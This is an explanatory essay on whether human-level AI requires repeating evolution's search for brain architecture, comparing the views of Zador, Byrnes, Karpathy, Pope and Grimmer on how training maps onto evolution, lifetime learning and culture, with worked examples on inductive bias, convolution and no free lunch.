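# Does building general intelligence require repeating evolution's search for brain architecture?

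## The two searches behind human intelligence

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), neuroscience and forecasting disagree about whether ordinary engineering can produce machines as intelligent as people, or whether something like biological evolution would have to happen again first. They disagree partly because a human adult's abilities have two sources. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection shaped a plan for the nervous system, which each person inherits through the genome. Over a couple of decades, each person then learns from experience a language, a few thousand faces and perhaps a trade. Researchers describe both processes as searches because they try out variations and keep what works better, although nobody directs evolution. The neuroscientist Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, describes learning as an inner loop that runs within a single life,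 inside an outer loop of evolution that runs across generations.

Engineers already have a working inner loop, which they call training. How much of the outer loop they also need is the open question.

### Four points, a line and a curve

Zador introduces the basic ideas by asking what comes next in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10. A straight line, f(x) = c₀ + c₁x, gives the same answer if x is the position in the sequence. The line has two adjustable numbers, and only c₀ = 0 and c₁ = 2 fit the data, so the fifth entry is 10.

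Now allow a polynomial of the fourth degree, with terms up to x⁴. It has five adjustable numbers and only four data points to fix them, so infinitely many curves pass through all four points. Each of them has the form

f(x) = 2x + k(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)

for some number k, because the product in brackets is zero at all four known positions. At the fifth position the product equals 24, and the prediction becomes 10 + 24k. Choosing k = 4/3 gives 42. Another choice of k gives any other number one likes, and the fit to the known data stays perfect.

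The *architecture* here is the form of the formula. In a network or a brain, it is the fixed plan of which units exist, how they connect and what they compute. The *parameters* are the adjustable numbers, which in a network are mostly connection strengths. A *model class* is everything one architecture can compute as its parameters vary, such as all straight lines. The *learning algorithm* is the rule that sets the parameters from data, for instance by repeatedly nudging each number in whichever direction shrinks the error. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others before it sees any data. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) says that both hypotheses and learning algorithms can carry such a bias, and that whether it helps depends on the true pattern behind the data. For example, a bias toward straight lines helps if the sequence is linear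 and hurts otherwise.

Zador drew the traditional lesson from the puzzle: a more flexible network needs more data, or it will overfit, reproducing its examples but failing on new ones. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks this lesson is too strong. He leaves all the coefficients of a high-degree polynomial free, but adds a penalty to the error that is larger for higher powers of x. The polynomial can still represent the same curves, but it uses the high powers only when they reduce the error enough to outweigh the penalty, so it fits a line to points that lie along one. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a hard restriction on what the model can express. He fitted second-degree, unpenalised 15th-degree and penalised 15th-degree polynomials to three problems of varying complexity, with varying amounts of data, and the penalised version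 did as well as or better than the others throughout.

In both brains and machines, a permissive architecture with the right preferences may serve the same purpose as restrictive wiring. Somebody or something still has to supply those preferences, and in the polynomial example Wilson supplied them himself.

*Human-level AI* is harder to define. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, mean systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. They expect the abilities of such systems to be uneven, since software already outperforms people in many fields. The related term artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard and applies the test batteries that psychologists use on people. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) fairly objects to all such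 standards because people differ greatly in schooling, culture and access to tools, and because human competence is itself an adaptation to a narrow range of tasks. This is a serious problem for proving theorems about general intelligence, but a loose comparison with people is enough for a question about evolution, because natural selection produced the ordinary human range.

### One search inside another

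Write *a* for an architecture, *w* for its parameters and *D* for the data or experience it learns from. The inner search is then

ŵ(a) = the w that minimises L(w, a, D)

and the outer search is

â = the a that maximises F(a, ŵ(a)).

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly the learner is doing on its own experience. *F* is the fitness, which measures how well the learner does once it has learned. Hats mark the best values, and the best parameters, ŵ(*a*), depend on the architecture *a*.

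| Symbol | Number puzzle | Animal | Automated design of a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Degree of the polynomial | Inherited plan of the nervous system | Layout of the network |
| w | Coefficients | Strengths of connections between neurons | Connection weights |
| D | The four known numbers | What the animal meets in its life | Training data |
| L | Error on those four numbers | Prediction error, lack of reward, or both | Error on the training data |
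| F | Accuracy on a fifth, unseen number | Number of offspring | Accuracy on separate data |

In the puzzle, the line and the curve both reduce *L* to zero, so only *F*, not the inner search, can distinguish them. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) sets up automatic network design the same way, with weights that minimise the loss on training data and an architecture that minimises the loss on separate validation data. Mathematicians call this kind of problem bilevel optimisation.

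The formula simplifies biology. No animal reaches the best possible *w*, and natural selection isn't guaranteed to reach the best *a*. The genome also influences the rules by which connections change and the state in which a newborn starts, so for an animal, *a* has to include these as well as the architecture. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) give a fuller version in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. At "birth", the genetic information, φ, sets up one system that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a controller that directs both. The two learning systems then change step by step as the agent interacts with its surroundings, while the controller stays fixed. φ changes only after a fitness function has scored the agent's whole life. In this version, *D* is not a fixed dataset, because what an animal experiences depends on what it does.

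Culture aside, what an individual has learned is lost when it dies. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes algorithms that work the same way. The inner loop's final parameters affect the score, but the algorithm then discards them and passes only the starting values and settings to the next round. Learning can still steer evolution. If every member of a species has to learn a useful skill, selection will favour those who start life closer to having it, and over many generations part of the skill becomes inborn. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) notes that it makes learning faster and more reliable but less flexible. The division of labour between *a* and *w* can therefore shift over evolutionary time.

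Nesting makes the outer search computationally demanding. For example, a current algorithm in *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) picks a network layout, sets the weights at random, lets the network adapt to rewards over many episodes and averages the results to get a single score for that layout. Dupoux and colleagues similarly note that an organism's whole life cycle is a single data point for the outer loop. If the outer search tries *N* candidates and one lifetime of learning takes *c* units of computation, the total is roughly *N* × *c*, plus the computation needed to simulate the environment.

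Architecture search can take shortcuts that were unavailable to natural selection, which had to wait for organisms to live and breed. Liu and colleagues blend the candidate operations into a continuous mixture, so that the architecture can be adjusted in small steps. They also estimate an architecture's trained weights, ŵ(a), from a single training step instead of training each candidate to the end.

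### Rerunning, copying and engineering

Someone who claims that AI must "replicate" evolution's search could mean at least three things, and they differ enormously in cost.

Repeating evolution's search literally would mean rerunning it in simulation. Shulman and Bostrom call the case for this the argument from evolutionary algorithms: if natural selection produced human intelligence without extraordinary luck, then computers that recreate the same amount of selection should produce something comparable. Nobody would need to understand intelligence for this to work. But it would require the full amount of computation, *N* × *c*, which Shulman and Bostrom judged to be far out of reach for a straightforward simulation.

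Shulman and Bostrom also give reasons why the search could require less computation. Engineers have electricity and do not need to evolve a metabolism. They can also select for intelligence directly, whereas much natural selection went into other traits, such as immune defenses against parasites and parasites' ways around them. However, evolution already had a realistic environment, while a simulation would have to compute one if a simple artificial environment proved inadequate. Shulman and Bostrom could not say how large the net saving would be, and the feasibility of this route depends on that unknown figure.

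Researchers could instead copy the result of evolution's search, since in principle they can read the design off existing brains. Zador thinks experimental neuroscience could do this, and he points to a project to map every synapse in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The work required would then depend on the difficulty of measurement and interpretation rather than on *N*. It would also depend on what is copied. Emulating a particular adult's brain would mean copying *w* as well as *a*, and would skip both searches, while copying only *a* would leave the learning still to do. Partial copies have already proved useful. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image, were partly inspired by the visual cortex. But a complete wiring map would not be enough to work out which details matter for intelligence and which only keep the mouse alive.

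Finally, engineers can replace evolution's search with their own. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares this to flight. People developed flying machines by studying birds and aerodynamics, building things, and changing what failed, rather than by breeding generations of machines. The essay matches the human genome with the code that engineers write, learning within a lifetime with training (though this match is disputed), and an adult's thinking with the trained system. Programmers take over the role of natural selection. Dupoux and colleagues likewise observe that the outer loop of present-day AI consists mostly of research teams who publish and share code.

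Engineering still takes computation, since testing an idea usually means training something. The hope is that people need far fewer trials than evolution did because they choose them with some understanding. Evolution's success supports this hope only indirectly. Shulman and Bostrom stress that inferring that engineers can create intelligence because evolution did requires a separate premise about how good engineers are, which the history of life cannot supply. Someone confident enough in engineers could reach the same conclusion without the evolutionary argument.

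Engineering and automated search are hard to separate in practice. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) divides such a search into a space of permitted architectures, a strategy for exploring it and a method for estimating performance. If people define the space by hand, they have done a good part of the design before the search begins.

### Hard design or simple design

At one extreme of the debate is the view that finding the brain's design is the hard part. On this view, good designs are so rare among the possible ones that evolution needed all its organisms and time to find one, and no much smaller search would succeed. Zador supplies much of the support for this view. He notes that colts walk within hours of birth and spiders hatch ready to hunt, which leaves little time for learning, and he credits the underlying wiring plans to selection among "countless quadrillions of individuals".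 He also argues that what people call general intelligence fits human capacities so closely that only a machine with a brain-like structure could have it. But Zador does not go as far as the extreme view. He suspects that the step from mouse to human was small, and he would rather copy the brain's design than search for it again.

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* takes the opposite view, that a simple design plus enough training suffices. It distinguishes learning algorithms from what they learn. A trained system is complicated because the world is, but the algorithm that trains it works by a few general principles, such as the expectation that things seen once will turn up again. People are good at writing down simple principles and training is good at absorbing complicated detail, so people should design the learning algorithm and leave the detail to training.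 The essay's main example is GPT-3, the 2020 language model, which acquired a good deal of common-sense knowledge from a simple objective, though the essay predicts that people will invent better learning algorithms. It argues that evolution took so long because a capable learning algorithm achieves little without a large enough brain, suitable rewards and a culture to learn from, and the earliest humans had almost nobody to learn from.

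Showing that the design is simple would not be enough, however, because a short design can still be hard to find. A four-digit code is short, but someone guessing it without hints faces ten thousand possibilities. A long design can be easy to reach if every small improvement brings some benefit. Shulman and Bostrom account for this in their two scenarios. In "Non-hard Intelligence", there are many simple algorithms and a smooth path of improvement towards them. In "Hard Intelligence", workable algorithms are rare and no such path exists, so evolution needed extraordinary luck. This second scenario is more pessimistic than the first pole, because even a faithful rerun of evolution would usually fail.

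Whether engineers must repeat evolution's search affects how much computation forecasters should expect human-level AI to need. The best-known forecast of this kind, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, compared the computation needed to train such a system with several biological quantities, including the computation in a human brain and in all the nervous systems of our evolutionary past. It then projected when AI developers would be able to afford each amount. If engineers have to rerun the outer search, the evolutionary quantity is the relevant one, and human-level AI is much further away. If they can supply the design themselves, a much smaller quantity may be enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, cautions that such forecasts rest on an undemonstrated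 link between brain-equivalent computation and general intelligence. The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the forecast's biggest error to underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Those improvements come from the engineers' own outer search.

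## What AI training corresponds to: evolution, a lifetime, or both

Anyone who uses a number from biology to forecast AI has to decide which biological process training resembles. This is hard because a network usually starts training with random connection strengths, and no animal starts life that way, so training has to supply some of what an animal inherits as well as what it learns.

Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), compares training to a lifetime of learning and the engineers' work to evolution. Quintin Pope, in the essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also prefers the lifetime comparison and adds culture to it. The philosopher Daniel Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* (2026), likens ordinary training to a lifetime too, but objects that no evolution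 came before it. Zador thinks training does the work of evolution and of learning at once. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*, that pre-training is a "crappy evolution". Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Patel doubted the comparison.

| Proposed by | Ordinary training resembles | What does evolution's work in AI |
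|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Learning within one lifetime | Engineers, who write the code |
| Zador | Evolution and lifetime learning combined | Training itself, plus any wiring that engineers build in |
| Karpathy | A crude substitute for evolution, in the case of pre-training | Imitation of human text |
| Patel | Evolution, but only so far as it produces an ability to learn | The part of pre-training that teaches a model to learn from its prompt |
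| Pope | Learning within one lifetime, from material that culture has built up | Engineers' tuning, which takes little of the computation |
| Grimmer | One lifetime with an almost blank start | Hand-coding, until meta-learning over many training runs replaces it |

### Engineers in evolution's place

Byrnes accepts that AI can have an outer and an inner algorithm, but he rejects a forecast he calls the evolution analogy, which he defines by three conditions. First, people write an outer algorithm that searches automatically for an inner one. Second, the outer algorithm does most of the design work, so people cannot tell how the result works by looking at it. Third, the inner algorithm is the AGI by itself and can work on hard new questions after the search has stopped, just as a person can think without further evolution.

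Byrnes finds it plausible that AGI will meet any two of these conditions. Without the second, the search does ordinary tuning, adjusting the number of layers or the learning rate in a design that people wrote and understand. Without the third, the learning algorithm keeps running while the system works. Byrnes thinks humans learn this way, since people constantly update what they know as they solve a problem or even hold a conversation, and he expects AGI to be similar.

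His case against all three together begins with precedent. Besides flight, he mentions robots, whose builders copied the idea of limbs and joints from animals, and artificial photosynthesis, where researchers automate only narrow choices such as which molecule goes in a particular spot. He also points out that, in AI itself, people invented every well-known learning algorithm. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, learned by a complicated combination of methods, and people wrote all of it except perhaps the values of some settings. In 2021 Byrnes knew of no state-of-the-art result from a learning rule that a machine had designed from scratch.

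Precedent can also support the other side. Engineers used to specify the visual features that a program should look for, but as Zador notes, modern deep networks learn such features from data. Byrnes therefore needs a principle that distinguishes learning algorithms from visual features. He thinks people should write the simple rules and leave complicated detail to training, and he adds that automated design suits algorithms that are complicated and also take little compute to run. An image classifier runs thousands of times a second, whereas a learning algorithm may occupy a supercomputer for weeks.

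The time and money each trial would take are a strong argument against relying on a blind outer search. If the model in each trial has to learn about the world from scratch, as every animal did, Byrnes guesses that one trial would take weeks or months, and possibly more than a year. An outer search that gets one result every few months receives perhaps dozens of bits of information, which is enough to tune some settings but not to find a new kind of learning. AlphaStar's training, by comparison, drew on many gigabytes. Programmers who had waited months for a result would study it and form hypotheses rather than leave the next step to a blind search. A rich enough laboratory could run many trials in parallel, but it would have to pay for all of them.

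Byrnes's point about simplicity is weaker. People may fail to find a simple algorithm, and he expects AGI to need several subsystems that do different kinds of calculation, like those he thinks the brain has. Such a design is less simple than the principle requires.

Byrnes also uses these subsystems to make an argument about speed. A neural network mostly multiplies matrices. If a search finds an inner algorithm that needs to sort lists, the network has to imitate sorting by multiplying matrices. A programmer who knew that the algorithm involved sorting would have written ordinary code for it, which could sort much faster on the same chip. Byrnes expects the difference in speed to reach orders of magnitude. This matters only if general intelligence needs many operations that networks perform badly, and there is some evidence that it doesn't. Karpathy observes that the transformer, the architecture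 behind current language models, learns patterns in text, audio and video alike.

### Learning that nobody programmed

Language models offer a direct test of Byrnes's principle because they can learn from a prompt while their parameters stay fixed, which researchers call *in-context learning*. Karpathy describes an experiment in which a network received pairs of numbers, x and y, that lay on a straight line, followed by an x without its y, and learned to supply the missing number. Each prompt used a new line, so the network couldn't store the answer in its parameters beforehand. It had to work out the line while reading, much as a person works out the pattern in 2, 4, 6, 8.

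Karpathy recalls that the researchers found signs of *gradient descent* inside the network. This is the step-by-step error reduction that engineers use in training. He believes they also set a network's weights by hand to carry out such steps. He adds that nobody knows how in-context learning works in large models. Language models acquired the ability from predicting text, without being trained for it directly as the straight-line network was.

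So an automated search did produce a kind of learning algorithm, which Byrnes thought such searches were bad at doing. He addressed this in a note about GPT-3 that he added to his essay. He doesn't count its in-context learning as the right type for AGI, partly because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once and needs further training to keep expanding its knowledge. Karpathy made a similar complaint four years later. He said a model with an empty prompt always restarts from the same place, whereas a sleeping person seems to move some of the day's events into long-term memory.

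This is a fair reason to deny that in-context learning amounts to human learning. But the principle still needs a correction, because testing a learning algorithm takes a lot of compute when each "lifetime" is long, and a prompt is a very short lifetime. A training run contains an enormous number of prompts, so the search gets plenty of feedback. In-context learning is therefore similar to the image classifier in how much compute the search needs.

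It also suggests an answer to Byrnes's question of how training could ever reward a system for learning if the system does better on every task by knowing more at the start. Training on ordinary text seems to reward learning, because no network can know the invented characters of an unpublished novel in advance. It will predict the later chapters better if it picks up the characters' names and habits from the earlier ones. It is much less clear whether this kind of training can produce learning that lasts for months. Patel suggested that training across many linked sessions might do so, but Karpathy was doubtful.

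Patel also compared how much storage a model has for each token (a word or part of one) of its training text and of its prompt. He calculated that the 70-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3 has about 0.07 bits of parameter storage per token of training text. While processing a prompt, it keeps a running record of about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage rather than learning, and much of the record may be redundant. Still, they fit Karpathy's description of the parameters as a hazy recollection of the internet and of the prompt as working memory.

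### Knowledge or an algorithm

Karpathy calls pre-training a crude evolution because, like evolution, it produces a system with a lot built in, whereas an untrained network lacks this. A zebra runs after its mother minutes after birth, and he thinks hardly any of that ability comes from learning. Engineers don't know how to run the process that gave the zebra this ability, but they can pre-train a network to imitate documents from the internet.

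His experience supports this. In OpenAI's early years he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It was supposed to learn from reward, but an agent that presses keys at random almost never earns any, so the learning couldn't get started. Developers now build such agents on language models, which can already interpret a web page because pre-training gave them a starting point, as evolution does for an animal.

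Patel objected to comparing pre-training to evolution because evolution doesn't supply knowledge. The genome is far too small to list the connections in a human brain, so it seems to pass on something more like an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, while pre-training seems to pass on the knowledge itself. Patel allowed that the comparison might still hold if pre-training also teaches a model how to learn.

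Karpathy replied that training gives a model both facts and, as it absorbs the patterns in text, internal circuits for tasks such as in-context learning. He wants to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core", since he suspects models rely on memory too much. While he was writing an unusual piece of software in 2025, coding models kept trying to replace his own method for coordinating several processors with the standard one.

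Karpathy's reply answers Patel only if the two products of pre-training, knowledge and reasoning ability, are separable. He called them unrelated, but this was a hypothesis, since he described removing the knowledge as future research. If reasoning ability turns out to depend on a large stock of remembered examples, pre-training has produced something quite different from what the genome carries.

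### Both searches in one training run

Zador bases his view on two meanings of "learning". In machine learning, the word means extracting regularities from data and storing them in a network's parameters. In biology, it covers only what an animal takes from its own experience, so biologists wouldn't say that an embryo learns to wire its retina. But evolution also extracts regularities. Zador describes it as a kind of reinforcement algorithm, one that learns from reward, with the number of offspring as the reward.

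A network that starts from random weights inherits nothing, so its training data must supply what an animal gets from both its ancestors' experience and its own. Zador concludes that "supervised evolution" would be "just as accurate (or inaccurate)" a name for training on labelled examples as the standard term, supervised learning. He adds that this artificial evolution may be much faster than natural evolution.

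If he is right, comparisons of how much data people and machines need are often unfair. One system he mentions, which answers questions about images, trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every second, day and night, for almost four months to hear as many answers. But the child inherited a brain that natural selection had prepared for seeing, so the system's greater need for data does not prove that its learning algorithm is poor.

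Grimmer tries to count the missing data for language. At 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years, an unbroken line of parents and children would have heard about 730 billion words. GPT-3 was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, and later models on trillions. Grimmer calls the similarity a remarkable coincidence, and it probably is just a coincidence. With 20-year generations, the line contains about 5,000 people, each of whom heard some 146 million words. Natural selection depended on who survived and had children, and very little of what anyone heard can have influenced that, whereas training uses every token to adjust the parameters. The estimate also follows a single line of descent and leaves out everyone else on whom selection acted.

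Ilya Sutskever, who founded Safe Superintelligence, told Patel (2025), in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This observation doesn't favour either Zador's mapping or Byrnes's. Under Zador's, part of the gap exists because models lack what people inherit from evolution, while under Byrnes's, it exists because engineers have not yet written code as good as the genome.

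In 2026 Patel raised a related objection with Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic. Drawing on the views of Rich Sutton, a reinforcement-learning researcher, Patel argued that a system with the true core of human learning should not need billions of dollars' worth of data and computation. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary, reports that Amodei agreed this was a puzzle but thought it probably doesn't matter, because language models are blank slates in ways that people are not. This is close to Zador's reasoning, although Zador concluded in 2019 that scaling up existing methods would not be enough.

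### Culture as a third store

Pope wrote his essay against the "sharp left turn", a forecast that AI systems will at some point gain abilities very suddenly, as humans did, while the methods that kept them safe stop working. Pope argues that what each animal learns is lost when it dies, and that human abilities jumped when people began to pass on some of what they had learned.

Pope roughly estimates that if a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in the time evolution makes one. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it still advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. This calculation assumes that a brain's update and a generation of selection are equally informative. Pope thinks the brain's update is probably better, but he doesn't measure either, so the calculation is stronger evidence that culture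 is faster than of how much faster it is.

Human abilities therefore draw on three sources of information. The genome holds what selection has preserved, and each brain holds what one person has learned. Culture holds what people have taught each other or written down, and it outlives them. Patel, summarising Pope, said that humans seem to have had modern brains 60,000 years ago but took up farming only about 10,000 years ago. They needed the time between to build up a culture worth learning from. AI systems don't have to wait, because developers can train them on the written part of that culture from the first day.

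Karpathy agreed only in part. In October 2025 he saw no sign that language models had a culture of their own, such as models writing books for other models to read. Humans inherited knowledge from earlier generations and added to it, but a system can inherit that knowledge without being able to add to it.

Culture also fits badly into a two-way choice between evolution and a lifetime, since neither has ever involved reading trillions of words. The people who wrote those words had evolved brains, so their text contains traces of the inherited design, such as what people notice and how they argue from one step to the next. A network can pick up some of these habits without anyone having found the brain architecture that produces them, and in that sense developers benefit from evolution's search without repeating it.

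Training on text gives developers only what people wrote down, and no text explains in usable detail how a foal controls its legs. Zador quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who regarded reasoning as a thin, recent layer on top of a billion years of sensory and motor experience. If Moravec was right, text gives developers the recent layer easily but helps much less with the old one.

Each step of evolution's outer search takes a whole generation of learning. Pope also says that AI laboratories would never divide their computation this way, because they get better results from one large run. They tune their methods on small models first. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, and Pope doubts that all the tuning used as much computation as the final run.

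He also discusses a method that does have two nested loops, model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML. *Meta-learning* means improving how a system learns over a series of training runs, and MAML searches for starting weights from which a network can learn new tasks quickly. It originally used 10 to 40 times more computation on its inner loop. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance. This shows that an inner loop may contribute very little even when it uses a lot of computation, though one method on particular tasks can't show that nested searches are always wasteful.

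### Evolution as gradient ascent

Byrnes and Pope stress how much evolution and training differ. Grimmer argues that, under certain assumptions, they are mathematically the same kind of process. He describes an organism's genotype as a list of continuous numbers, φ, and a population as a distribution P(φ) over such lists. One generation changes the distribution by

P′(φ) ∝ [F(φ) P(φ)] ∗ N(0, μ²).

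The fitness F(φ) multiplies the share of each genotype, so that fitter ones become more common. The star stands for blurring the result with a bell curve of width μ, which represents mutation. The whole population is hard to track, so Grimmer divides it into small bell-shaped groups and follows one of them. Its average genotype changes by

φ′ = φ + σ² ∇ log F(φ) + ξ.

∇ log F(φ) is the gradient, the direction in which the logarithm of fitness rises fastest. The average moves that way because group members further in that direction leave more offspring. How far it moves depends on σ², the group's genetic variance, since selection has no effect on a group whose members are identical. The last term, ξ, is random noise. It appears because Grimmer keeps the variance small by repeatedly picking a smaller group at random. The formula is noisy gradient ascent, which is noisy gradient descent with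 the sign of the gradient step reversed.

Next he needs a fitness function that rewards learning. He imagines young birds that must identify a series of predators. Each mistake kills the bird with probability ε, and the survivors get one opportunity to breed. Suppose ε is 10 per cent and two birds both learn to identify predators perfectly, one after five mistakes and the other after twenty. The first survives childhood with probability 0.9⁵, about 59 per cent, and the second with probability 0.9²⁰, about 12 per cent. Selection therefore acts on the whole course of learning, even when the final skill is the same.

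If fₙ is the probability of a mistake at the *n*th predator, and all survivors have the same number of offspring, then

log F = Σ log(1 − ε fₙ).

Grimmer adds up performance over every stage of learning, an approach derived from childhood mortality. MAML, an engineering method that searches for good starting weights, scored only the end result. Its successor, MAML++, also adds up performance over every stage, a change introduced to make training more stable.

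In his model, the genotype sets both the bird's starting weights and its learning rule, and the gradient has a part for each. If one generation had to spot brown snakes on red earth and the next had to spot alligators in murky water, inborn knowledge of snakes would soon be useless. An inborn ability to detect edges would still help every generation, and a better learning rule might too. The environment determines which of these traits selection favours.

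Philosophers call the view that much of the mind's content is inborn *nativism*, and the view that it comes from experience *empiricism*. Engineers usually start from random weights and apply a learning rule that they wrote themselves. According to Grimmer, this imposes empiricism "by engineering fiat" without ever testing it against nativism. He grants that the architecture and the way of choosing random weights already build something in. But he argues that the success of networks that learn almost everything can't show that human minds do too, because nobody let those networks evolve inborn content.

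Grimmer aims the charge mainly at cognitive science, where it is sound. He also addresses engineers, citing Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" that general methods that use more computation eventually beat hand-coded expertise. He says that, by this standard, people should let a search find learning rules instead of writing them by hand. This is a prediction about performance, and Grimmer leaves the experiments that would test it to others.

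The derivation also assumes that organisms reproduce asexually, that their genotypes vary continuously, and that mutations follow a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction. Each group must be narrow enough that log fitness curves only gently across it. The chance of dying from a mistake and the architecture are both held constant. Grimmer fixes the architecture for simplicity and thinks the framework could be extended, but the current version does not model how an architecture arises, which is the question in dispute here.

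A follow-up paper, *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026), answers the objection that real genomes consist of discrete letters. Grimmer points out that biologists have long described traits such as size with continuous equations, in which selection already takes the form of a gradient. The paper also extends the result from plain gradient methods to several more advanced ones. The result still holds only for asexual organisms. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes that work well together, so the equivalence does not yet cover the lineage that led to humans.

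The two processes can share a formula and still require different amounts of computation. To compute the gradient exactly, an engineer has to trace how a small change in the genotype would affect every later step of learning. This is manageable for a short simulated childhood, but Pope estimates that a human childhood contains more than a billion steps.

### What the mappings imply for feasibility

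Byrnes and Zador disagree less than the table suggests, because they ask different questions. Byrnes asks who designs the learning algorithm, and so far people have designed nearly all of it. Zador asks where a trained system's information comes from, and he seems right that training data must make up for what the system didn't inherit. A system can have handwritten training code and still need far more data than a child does.

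If Byrnes is right, human-level AI is feasible as long as people are clever enough to invent the algorithm. Under Zador's mapping, a training run is larger than a lifetime but smaller than evolution, because training adjusts each connection directly, while natural selection could change connections only through the genome. Neither view supports a forecast that assumes training needs the same amount of computation as one human childhood. Byrnes's view comes closest, but only once engineers have an algorithm as good as the one people inherit.

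Karpathy's mapping is encouraging about the starting point, since pre-training already exists and works. It is still uncertain whether pre-training has also produced a general ability to learn. Patel's objection suggests testing whether a system can keep building on new experience long after training. Passing exams on what it has read would not be enough. Pope's argument removes one reason for expecting a huge outer search, though it relies on a culture that human evolution had already made possible.

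Grimmer's framework would matter most to someone who wants a machine that learns language from as few words as a child hears. He expects that to require evolutionary amounts of data spread over many simulated lifetimes. A developer who can train on trillions of words doesn't need such a machine. However, *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports Sutskever's prediction that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do, and that progress will again depend on research. If so, developers still have to do some of the searching that evolution did, and the effort required depends on how many ideas they must try before one produces a model that generalises as well as a person does.

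## How much a genome can specify, and what inherited structure saves

A developer whose architecture is worse than the brain's can often compensate with more data. How much more depends on what the architecture leaves out.

Let R(f) be the average error that a function f makes on new examples. Call the best possible function f₀, the best function that architecture *a* can compute fₐ, and the function that training actually arrives at f̂. Then

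R(f̂) − R(f₀) = [R(fₐ) − R(f₀)] + [R(f̂) − R(fₐ)].

The first bracket is the *approximation error*. It is large when the model class contains no good function, as when someone fits a straight line to data from a curve. No amount of data reduces it. The second bracket is the *estimation error*, which arises because a small sample isn't enough to identify the best function in the class. It shrinks as the data grows. A restrictive architecture keeps the estimation error small but risks a large approximation error. Zador describes nearly the same tension as a tradeoff between bias and variance.

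### Nine weights or a million

A network layer that turns a 32 by 32 image into another of the same size, for instance by blurring it, has 1,024 input pixels and 1,024 output pixels. If the layer is fully connected, every output pixel has its own connection to every input pixel, which makes 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. A convolutional layer with a single 3 by 3 filter computes each output pixel from the input pixel at the same position and its eight neighbours, using the same nine weights for every output pixel.

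Blurring is the same operation at every position, so both layers can do it perfectly, but they need very different amounts of data to learn it. Each training pair, a sharp image and its blurred version, provides one equation per output pixel. In the fully connected layer, each output pixel has its own 1,024 unknown weights, so the learner needs at least 1,024 pairs. In the convolutional layer, all 1,024 equations from one pair constrain the same nine weights, so a single reasonably varied image is enough.

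If the blurred images contain random noise with variance σ², both layers need more. With ordinary least-squares fitting, the estimation error is roughly σ² times the number of unknown weights, divided by the number of equations. For *n* training pairs that gives

fully connected: 1,024 σ² / n

convolutional: 9 σ² / (1,024 n).

The fully connected layer therefore needs about 116,500 times as many images to reach the same accuracy.

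The saving depends on the assumption that position doesn't matter. Suppose the true operation treats the edges of the picture differently, so that even the best single filter has an error of σ²/100. The convolutional layer is still far better with a few thousand images. But more images don't reduce its approximation error, while they do reduce the fully connected layer's estimation error, so the fully connected layer is more accurate beyond about 102,000 images.

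The fully connected layer can also compute anything the convolutional one can, by setting nine of each output pixel's weights to the filter's values and the rest to zero. Enough data can therefore substitute for the built-in structure. That might make a search for architectures unnecessary, but in this case it would take 116,500 times as much data. The factor is so large partly because least squares is not biased toward any of the million weights. A penalty on connections between distant pixels, a soft bias of the kind Wilson recommends, would greatly reduce the factor while still allowing every connection.

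### What no free lunch rules out

A learner must prefer some possibilities over others to predict better than chance. There are eight strings of three binary digits. Suppose each string has a yes-or-no label and a learner has seen five of the labels. The other three labels can come in eight combinations, all consistent with what the learner has seen. If all eight are equally likely, any method of prediction gets 1.5 of the three right on average, the same as tossing a coin.

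David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem generalises this. If every possible pattern is equally likely, no learner beats any other on examples it hasn't seen. Zador uses a related form, in which every learning method does badly on some distribution of data. He infers that every learner needs explicit or implicit restrictions on what it can learn.

The theorem averages over all conceivable patterns, and nearly all of those are noise. In the actual world, objects keep their shape when they move and nearby things tend to be alike. A learner that expects such regularities may do well on almost every problem people care about, and will fail only on patterns that don't occur in the actual world. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that general intelligence is impossible, as is sometimes claimed. Nor does it imply that a brain's particular wiring is indispensable, because it sets no minimum on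 how elaborate a learner's expectations have to be. They could take up a page of code or most of a genome.

### Dense data in place of rules

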